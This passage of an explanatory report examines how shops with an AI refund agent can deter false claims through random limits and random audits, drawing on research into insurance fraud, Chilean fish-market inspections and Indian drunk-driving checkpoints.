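When applicants saw only small samples of results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The loss was still about four points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. The lender had set a high bar because it expected applicants to improve their details, and creditworthy people who guessed wrong failed to clear it. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants lost an approval they would have had under a published rule. However, Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy reduced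 errors.

The losses were greatest for people with few useful contacts. In a simulation based on Prosper's social network, one applicant would have qualified if she had given her true details. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application, and was refused because of the change.

A refund limit should do less damage of this kind, because an honest claim above it goes to an employee and can still succeed even if the customer guessed the limit wrong. But a customer who hears a false rumour that the limit is $60 may cut a genuine $80 claim to $60, and so lose $20 that a better-informed customer would get.

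### Changing a hidden limit

A shop might try to keep users from gaming its secret limit by changing it every month. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an operator that adjusts its rule as it learns from mistakes. Users can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Each rule in that average counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is a memory parameter.

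They proved that in the worst case secrecy can multiply the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different situations that users can disguise as the same one. Both results apply to operators that choose their rules without randomness. Secrecy makes learning harder because the operator learns from people who were responding to something other than its current rule. A shop that moved its limit from $100 to $80 without saying so would still receive many claims for $99, and it could learn little from them about how customers behave under an $80 limit.

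In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) let the operator draw its rule at random in each round. Before the user responds, the operator announces either the rule it drew or only the odds. Citing earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues, they report that hiding the drawn rule can be much worse for the operator. It may keep making more mistakes than the best fixed rule at a steady rate, however long it learns, whereas announcing the drawn rule allows that rate to shrink towards zero.

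This seems to contradict Geary and Gouk, whose users never see the result of the draw, but the two papers set different tasks. Geary and Gouk's operator knows its user population and chooses the best odds once. Hutton and colleagues' operator starts without that knowledge and faces the worst possible sequence of users, so it draws at random mainly to stop them from exploiting its next choice.

Part of their method is to accept everyone in some randomly chosen rounds. Nobody has a reason to alter their details in those rounds, so the operator sees the true ones and can discard rules that would have failed. This reduces mistakes over short periods. But Hutton and colleagues proved that, over long periods, random methods face the same minimum number of mistakes that earlier researchers had established for non-random methods.

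A refund desk can't copy either idea directly. If the shop told customers their limit before they filed a claim, someone with a false claim would ask for that amount and collect $100 on average. If it announced that it would pay everyone today, people would claim more, because they choose the amount as well as whether to lie. The shop can safely publish the range and the odds, but it should keep each draw secret.

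### Keeping to the announced odds

A random limit works only if users believe the operator will stick to it, and the operator has a reason not to. Braverman and Garg proved that, in their model, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the operator could do even better by switching to a different rule after users have responded. In their smallest example, the random rule leaves nobody with a reason to pretend to be qualified. The operator could then reject everyone who looks unqualified and be right every time, but users would start pretending again as soon as they noticed.

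A manager at the shop might see that hardly anyone claims $99 any more and that employees spend hours reviewing genuine $90 claims, and propose a return to the fixed $100 limit. The proposal would seem reasonable, and the shop would have fewer claims to review until customers found out that the limit was fixed again.

Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness to make the promise credible. If a program computes each limit from the order number and a secret key, the shop can give an auditor a fingerprint of the key in advance. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the key without revealing it. The auditor can later check the key against it and recompute a sample of past limits. This would also settle complaints from customers who suspect that an employee chose their limit after seeing the claim.

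Braverman and Garg propose noisier information as an alternative to random decisions. If the operator sees only a blurred version of each person's features, a small change to those features no longer guarantees a better result, even under a fixed rule. They argue that an institution can more easily commit to not having information than to ignoring what it has. A shop always knows the exact amount of a claim, so it could use this approach only for other inputs to a risk score.

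### Identical claims, different treatment

If the limit is drawn at random, two customers can report the same $90 lamp broken on the same day, and one gets the money in seconds while the other waits two days for an employee. The second customer has an understandable complaint. Braverman and Garg note that in some settings the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, which would rule out a random decision.

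Geary and Gouk accept that the concern is valid, but reply that fixed rules are flawed too. A fixed rule is either easy to game or strict enough to reject some deserving people, who are often the least able to game it. A random rule makes gaming less worthwhile, which eases the pressure to do it and reduces the disadvantage to people who can't. It is also compatible with transparency requirements, because the operator can publish the odds in full.

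This reply depends on the model's assumptions that the operator knows how much effort gaming takes, that the effort is the same for everyone, and that users respond to the average outcome. It also requires that most of the people the rule discourages be dishonest. If honest customers give up on genuine claims because they dislike uncertainty, the random rule harms the people it was supposed to protect.

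A fixed rule can also be unfair when one group finds it harder than another to change its features. Braverman and Garg describe two equally qualified groups of different sizes that differ in this way. Across a wide range of difficulty levels, the most accurate fixed rule made more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group found change harder or easier. With a suitable amount of noise in the features, the operator's best rule became equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases more accurate overall.

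At a refund desk, the draw decides only whether an employee reviews the claim, so the two customers with broken lamps should both get $90 in the end. But reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 5% of honest claims, a customer with a genuine $90 claim has a 2% chance of losing the refund because of the draw, compared with no chance under the fixed limit.

The fixed limit is also arbitrary, since a single cent can decide whether an employee reviews a claim. With the random limit, the chance of review is about 50% both just below and just above $100. Everyone who reads the published odds also has the same information, whereas a secret limit favours customers with well-informed friends.

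The shop can limit the burden on honest customers by setting the bottom of the range above most genuine claims and by reviewing the rest quickly. It should also tell its employees that a claim below the top of the range reached them by chance. Otherwise they may take the escalation as a sign of fraud and refuse honest claims more often.

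## Random audits of requests below the limit

A shop can keep its $100 limit fixed and public and still make small false claims risky by fully checking a few randomly chosen claims below the limit. Customers then know which amounts the agent pays within seconds, but not whether an employee will later investigate their claim.

### How often the shop has to check

Let g be the amount a false claim brings in and p the chance of an audit. Assume for now that audits catch every false claim, and that a caught customer gives up the g dollars and loses a further F dollars in some other way. The claim then gains g with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p. It stops paying when (1 − p)g is no larger than pF, that is, when

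p ≥ g/(g + F).

For a $100 refund and a penalty F of $900, the shop has to audit 10% of claims. If it only refuses the false claims it catches, F is zero and it has to audit every claim, because dishonest customers lose nothing by trying.

| Further loss if caught (F) | Audit rate for a $25 claim | For a $50 claim | For a $100 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $25 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
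| $100 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| $300 | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| $900 | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The same rate comes from considering someone who files false claims until an audit catches one. This person first collects g(1 − p)/p on average, and the formula gives the audit rate at which that amount equals F. With $100 claims and a 10% audit rate, the average is $900. In an earlier example, a refund group spent $60 to make an account look unconnected to its others. If losing the account is the only penalty, a 10% audit rate leaves the group with an average profit of $840 per account. The audit rate would have to be 62.5% to make such accounts unprofitable.

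### What a caught customer can lose

A shop can't fine anyone, so F has to be the loss of something the customer values. The shop can send all the customer's later claims to an employee, cancel loyalty points or close the account. It can also go to the police, as the Guangzhou crab seller did, but few sellers would do that over $100.

For an ordinary customer, these losses are small. Someone who makes three genuine claims a year and would pay $5 to avoid each wait loses $15 a year when automatic refunds stop, or $60 over four years. If they also lose $40 in loyalty points, F is $100, and the shop would have to audit half of all $100 claims. These figures are illustrative. F is close to zero for someone who can open a new account in a minute.

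The shop can raise F by checking a caught customer's earlier refunds. If a customer has collected $600 on false claims and would have to pay it back, F is $600 and an audit rate of only 14% is enough. This works best against people who have cheated most, provided the shop can recover the money.

Intermediaries have much more to lose. A repair firm that earns $3,000 a month from an insurer's customers would lose $36,000 a year if the insurer stopped accepting its estimates. Auditing 1.4% of its estimates would be enough to make a $500 exaggeration unprofitable, but the same rate would do almost nothing to deter a customer with a throwaway account.

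Refusing an inflated claim entirely also adds to F. A customer who lost $40 and claims $95 stands to gain $55. If the shop still pays the genuine $40 after an audit, the customer risks nothing. If it pays nothing, the customer risks the $40, and the required audit rate falls to 55/95, or 58%. But customers who overestimate a loss by mistake also lose the money they are owed.

### Audits that make mistakes

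Real audits miss some false claims. If they catch a share d of them, the required rate becomes

p ≥ g/(d(g + F)).

With F = $900, deterring a false $100 claim takes an audit rate of 12.5% if audits catch 80% of false claims, and 20% if they catch half. If d, the share of false claims that audits catch, is smaller than g/(g + F), even auditing every claim isn't enough. For example, if F = $100 and a customer falsely says that a $100 jar arrived broken and that they threw away the pieces, an audit that catches such lies less than half the time won't deter them.

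Sprains are hard to verify, and insurers seem to respond by paying less for them. University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* describes an analysis by Keith Crocker and Sharon Tennyson of nearly 13,000 car injury claims. For each additional dollar of financial loss claimed, insurers paid about 71 cents for sprains and 78 cents for injuries that are easier to verify, such as fractures. Crocker argues that partial payment is the best strategy when an audit can't establish the true loss, because it reduces the reward for exaggerating. A shop could pay 80% of each claim it can't check, but honest customers would also lose a fifth of what they are owed.

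Audits can also punish honest people by mistake. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 honest claims for $100 each, and its auditor wrongly judges 2% of honest claims to be false. With F = $100, the shop audits 5,000 claims and punishes 100 honest people, who lose a total of $10,000 in addition to their refunds. With F = $900, it audits 1,000 claims and punishes 20 honest people, who lose a total of $18,000 in addition to their refunds. Heavier penalties require fewer audits and harm fewer people, but each of those people loses much more. A shop that relies on heavy penalties therefore needs a second person to hear appeals.

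### Why chance can do better than a cut-off

The economic theory of audits begins with *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which studies contracts where only one party knows the facts unless someone pays to verify them. If the decision to verify can't depend on chance, the best contract has a cut-off. One party verifies every report on one side of the cut-off and makes the same payment for every report on the other, so nobody gains by changing an unverified report. In insurance, people who lost nothing can also file a claim, so the fixed payment has to be zero. Policyholders therefore bear their own small losses, and the insurer verifies the large ones.

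A refund agent keeps the cut-off but drops the fixed payment, which gives everyone a reason to ask for more.

Later work showed that random audits are better than a cut-off in very general circumstances. The refund example shows why. With F = $900, auditing 10.9% of $110 claims is enough to deter false ones, but a $100 limit sends every such claim to an employee. Claims of $90 need an audit rate of 9.1% but get no check. If the shop receives 100 genuine claims of each size, the limit costs $1,000 in reviews and does nothing to deter false $90 claims. Random audits at the two required rates would cost about $200 and deter false claims of both sizes.

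Because the rate rises gradually with the amount, reaching 36% for a $500 claim, customers have no fixed threshold to stay under. But all of this depends on F. When F is zero, random checks can reduce the gain from a false claim, as drawing the limit at random does, but they can't make the claim unprofitable.

The theory also supports rewarding people whose claims turn out to be true. For a customer tempted to exaggerate, a reward of r dollars for passing an audit has the same effect as raising F by r, because the customer loses the reward if an audit exposes the exaggeration. In the dinner set example, a $15 reward lowers the required audit rate from 58% to 50%. The reward also compensates honest customers for the trouble of being audited. It doesn't deter invented claims, because someone with no loss has no true claim to be rewarded for.

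A shop with few employees may have time for only a fixed number of audits. If it does 20 a week and receives 200 claims, the audit rate is 10%. If the number of claims doubles, the rate falls to 5%, which is too low to deter a false $100 claim even with F = $900. More people may then file false claims, which lowers the rate further. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses a related problem, how to divide a resource among people who all want more when only some of them can be audited. The best method combines targeted random audits with changes in how much people receive. During a surge, the shop could similarly lower the agent's limit to $47, the largest false claim that a 5% audit rate deters when F is $900.

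### Targeting suspicious claims

A shop can audit some types of claim more often than others. Insurers give claims a fraud score and investigate those with high scores more often. D'Arcy, Derrig and Weisberg (2010), in *The Economics of Insurance Fraud Investigation*, examined how this worked for car injuries in Massachusetts, where insurers can have a doctor of their choice examine the claimant. In 1996 data from four large insurers, the insurers requested examinations for 32% of strain and sprain claims and 14% of claims for other injuries. The results favoured the insurer in 59% of completed examinations for strains and sprains and 55% of those for other injuries. D'Arcy and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the extra examinations were deterring false sprain claims as well as finding them. However, adjusters chose which claims to examine, which could also have evened out the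 rates.

Examining claims with moderate fraud scores saved the most money, a net 14.4% counting both the medical payments and any later liability settlement. Examining slightly suspicious claims roughly broke even, and examining the least and most suspicious claims lost money. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest that a medical examination can show that someone is getting too much treatment, but isn't the right tool for a staged accident. A shop could make the same mistake by asking an organised group for more photographs instead of comparing the group's accounts.

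Targeted audits also have to leave every user some chance of being checked. If the shop audits only accounts with poor scores, users with good scores are as safe as they were under the fixed limit, and groups will build up clean accounts before using them to cheat. With 100 audits for 1,000 claims, the shop could check 5% of the 900 that look ordinary and 55% of the 100 that look suspicious. Cheating on an ordinary-looking claim would then still carry some risk, but a 5% audit rate is enough to deter it only if F is large.

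### Paying for audits that find nothing

An audit programme that deters everyone finds no false claims. A manager who sees that a year of $10 audits has found nothing will want to end them, and if customers notice that the audits have stopped, false claims will return.

This problem can cancel the whole benefit of auditing. By the earlier break-even rule, a $10 audit of a $100 claim pays for itself only if at least 10% of claims are false. A shop that audits only when it expects to recover its costs therefore stops when the false share drops below 10% and resumes when it rises above. In the model's equilibrium, the share settles at 10%, so 90 honest claims a month are accompanied by ten false ones. If F is $900, the shop audits ten claims for $100 and catches one false claim on average, while the nine false claims it misses cost $900. The total of $1,000 is what it would have lost without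 any audits. A shop that committed to auditing 10% of claims would pay $90 for nine audits and receive no false claims.

Delegating audit decisions can make a commitment to audit believable. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) considered a government that can't bind itself to an income tax audit policy. Such a government can do as well as one that can bind itself if it hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends on a few publicly observable totals. A shop could likewise pay its audit team for completing the announced number of audits, regardless of the results. A program can also select the claims to audit and prevent a manager from skipping them.

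Auditors who never find anything may stop looking carefully, as tired reviewers do. The shop could plant some false claims among the audits. The share that auditors catch would give an estimate of d, the chance that an audit detects a false claim, which the shop otherwise has to guess.

Audits are also less attractive when someone else gets the savings. D'Arcy and colleagues analyse this as a game between competing insurers. In one of their examples, a medical examination costs $300 and would save $200 in medical payments and $360 in a later liability settlement. A company responsible for both would order it. But the injured person's own insurer pays the medical costs, while the other driver's insurer usually pays the settlement. If the two companies can't reclaim payments from each other, the first insurer benefits from ordering the examination only if there is at least a 28% chance that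 it will have to pay the settlement too. Each company can then do best by investigating too little, although all would gain if everyone investigated more. D'Arcy and colleagues suggest sharing the costs, which is similar to a 1996 proposal by the economist Pierre Picard.

The Massachusetts figures only partly fit this account. Across three sets of claims, examinations roughly broke even on medical payments alone, with results between a 0.8% loss and a 0.2% saving. Including liability settlements raised the net saving to between 3.8% and 8.7%. Insurers were ordering examinations even though much of the benefit went to other companies, and D'Arcy and colleagues conclude that they were probably ordering too many, not too few.

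In the set with the largest savings, nearly half of the gross savings came from examinations that claimants never attended. A shop that asks for a broken lamp back might see a similar effect, because some people will drop the claim, and not all of them will be dishonest. The Massachusetts estimates compare average payments between groups of claims, so they count it as a saving when an honest person gives up. They also leave out false claims that people never filed because of the examinations, and this deterrence is the main benefit the audit formula describes.

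### Inspections of fish stalls in Chile

The formula assumes that people know the audit rate and can't do anything about an audit. An experiment in Chile tested what happens when they learn. The government bans fishing for and selling Pacific hake every September, while the fish reproduce. During the 2015 ban, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) worked with the fisheries authority to test different ways of inspecting street markets. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, which was about two weeks' earnings. The combined penalty was a much larger F than most shops could impose.

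The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between markets on set days. Inspectors visited 83 groups chosen at random, some on a regular weekly schedule and others on days that varied. Some groups got one visit a week and others got more. Mystery shoppers, who didn't know which markets were being inspected, made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake.

| Type of inspection | Change in stalls selling hake in any form, compared with uninspected groups |
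|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6 percentage points (not significant) |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 points |
| High frequency | −7 points (not significant) |
| Low frequency | −16 points |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The difference between frequent and infrequent visits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.280), so the experiment shows that more visits did no better, but not that they did worse.

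Vendors also learned how to pass an inspection. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and said it was from August, before the ban, and inspectors were much less likely to fine these vendors. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit virtually all were. The shoppers found no vendors doing either in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one, but 4% did in uninspected markets closer by, which suggests that the tricks spread by word of mouth.

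The 70% is a share of the vendors who kept selling, so it would have risen without any learning if the vendors who sold openly were the ones who stopped. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance. But inspections very likely caused some of the hiding and freezing, since neither occurred in the more distant markets.

Their model shows how evasion weakens deterrence. Suppose a trick costs k dollars and lets a false claim survive an audit with probability h. In the terms used for refunds, the trick stops paying when

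p ≥ (g − k)/((1 − h)(g + F)).

For a $100 claim with a penalty of F = $900, the required audit rate rises from 10% to 18% if the user has a $10 trick that fools an audit half the time, and to 30% if the trick works 70% of the time. Each inspection makes vendors expect more inspections, which discourages selling, but it also helps them learn to evade the next one, which raises h, the chance that a trick works. In simulations of the model, frequent visits worked better than infrequent ones at first, then worse for a while because vendors learned faster, and better again in the long run. A one-month experiment can't show whether real vendors would have followed the same course.

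The authority also tried a cheaper measure that worked almost as well, sending letters and putting up posters that asked shoppers to respect the ban. Hake sales fell by 13 points in those areas without inspections. No vendors there hid or froze their fish, presumably because there were no inspections to evade.

### Checkpoints for drunk drivers in India

Drivers in Rajasthan avoided police checkpoints mainly by taking other roads. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) tested a campaign against drunk driving in 223 police station areas. Stations in 76 of these areas held no checkpoints, and the rest held one to three a week, from 7 to 10 in the evening. Some stations always used the road where the police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, while others moved at random between that road and the next two best.

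Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25%. The paper's abstract lists these reductions as effects of the rotating checkpoints, but its results section lists them as averages for all stations with checkpoints. Where checkpoints rotated, night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36%, though the fall in deaths is only weakly significant. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

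The police caught fewer drunk drivers at fixed checkpoints as the weeks passed, but the number held steady at rotating checkpoints, even though two of the three roads were supposedly worse places to look. Along with the accident figures, this suggests that many drivers avoided the fixed checkpoint by taking another road. A shop would have the same problem if it audited only claims between $90 and $100, because users who noticed would ask for $85.

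Rotation isn't always the best approach. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to compare ways of allocating 20 checkpoints. Drivers had apparently expected the campaign to last about three days. Under those beliefs, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 40% on the main road, which cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the campaign in advance raised the reduction to 72%. If drivers already knew how the police worked, a 20-day campaign with 90% of checkpoints on the main road cut drunk driving by 97%, because those drivers needed only a sign that a campaign had begun and knew they could be stopped on other roads too. These numbers come from simulations, and the second situation is far from anything the experiment observed, but they suggest that what people believe about checks can matter as much as where the checks happen.

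### Audits that users never see

Fish vendors and drivers knew when someone had inspected them, but a customer may never find out that a shop has audited a refund. After the agent pays, an employee can check the claim against the carrier's records, the packing footage and claims from linked accounts without contacting anyone.

Random audits should slow down customers' learning about how to evade checks. Customers who get away with a false claim can't tell whether it passed an audit or nobody checked it, so they don't know which false claims work. This advantage disappears when the auditor has to ask for a photograph or the item itself. Customers then see what evidence the shop asks for and can describe it on a forum, so the shop should vary its requests.

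Hidden audits also have a disadvantage, because customers learn about the risk more slowly. At an audit rate of 10%, a customer has a 35% chance of making ten false claims without a single audit. The Chilean model gives a simple way to track the customer's beliefs. A customer who starts as if they had seen two audits in 20 claims expects a 10% rate. After ten more claims with no sign of an audit, they have seen two in 30, and their estimate drops to 6.7%. If F is $900, false $100 claims now look profitable, although the real rate hasn't changed.

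Evidence from American roads also suggests that people respond to checks they can see. Matsuzawa (2025), in *The Deterrent Effect of Targeted and Salient Police Enforcement*, studied state laws that ban checkpoints for impaired driving. In the five years after a ban, deaths related to impaired driving rose by 12.4%. Arrests for impaired driving rose too, so drivers still risked getting caught, but this evidently didn't make up for the loss of the checkpoints. A checkpoint also takes drunk drivers off the road that night, so deterrence may not explain the whole difference.

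The shop can tell customers that it audits refunds without revealing how. Before a customer files a claim, the shop can state that it checks one in ten refunds after payment. When an audit finds nothing wrong, it can thank the customer and add a small credit, which also serves as the reward for honesty. Honest customers would then tell others that audits happen, but they couldn't explain how to pass one. But announcing the audits helps only if the penalty is large enough. If the shop merely takes back the money from false claims, telling people that it checks one in ten would reassure anyone thinking of cheating.

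Auditing after payment creates another problem, because the shop has to get its money back. If it can't, a caught customer keeps g and loses only F, and the required rate becomes

p ≥ g/F.

With F = $900, this raises the required audit rate only from 10% to 11%. With F = $60, no rate is high enough, because a customer who abandoned the account would be $40 ahead even if the shop audited every $100 refund.

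The shop could avoid this by choosing claims for audit before the agent pays, but the delay would reveal the audit. Users could then withdraw false claims without penalty unless the shop completed the audit anyway. The shop could instead pay immediately in store credit that turns into cash after a week, and audit claims during that week. Honest customers could spend the credit at once, and the shop could cancel credit from a false claim or stop an order paid for with it. Auditing soon after the claim also helps the auditor, because customers are less likely to have thrown the broken item away.

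No published experiment seems to have tested how customers respond to audits of an AI agent's decisions, but a shop could run one. It would tell a random half of its customers about the audits and audit both halves at the same rate. To measure the effect, it would also check a separate random sample of claims from each half without the customers' knowledge. These checks would serve the same purpose as the mystery shoppers in Chile. About 200 claims from each half would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share of false claims from 20% to 10%. At $10 each, the checks would cost about $4,000.
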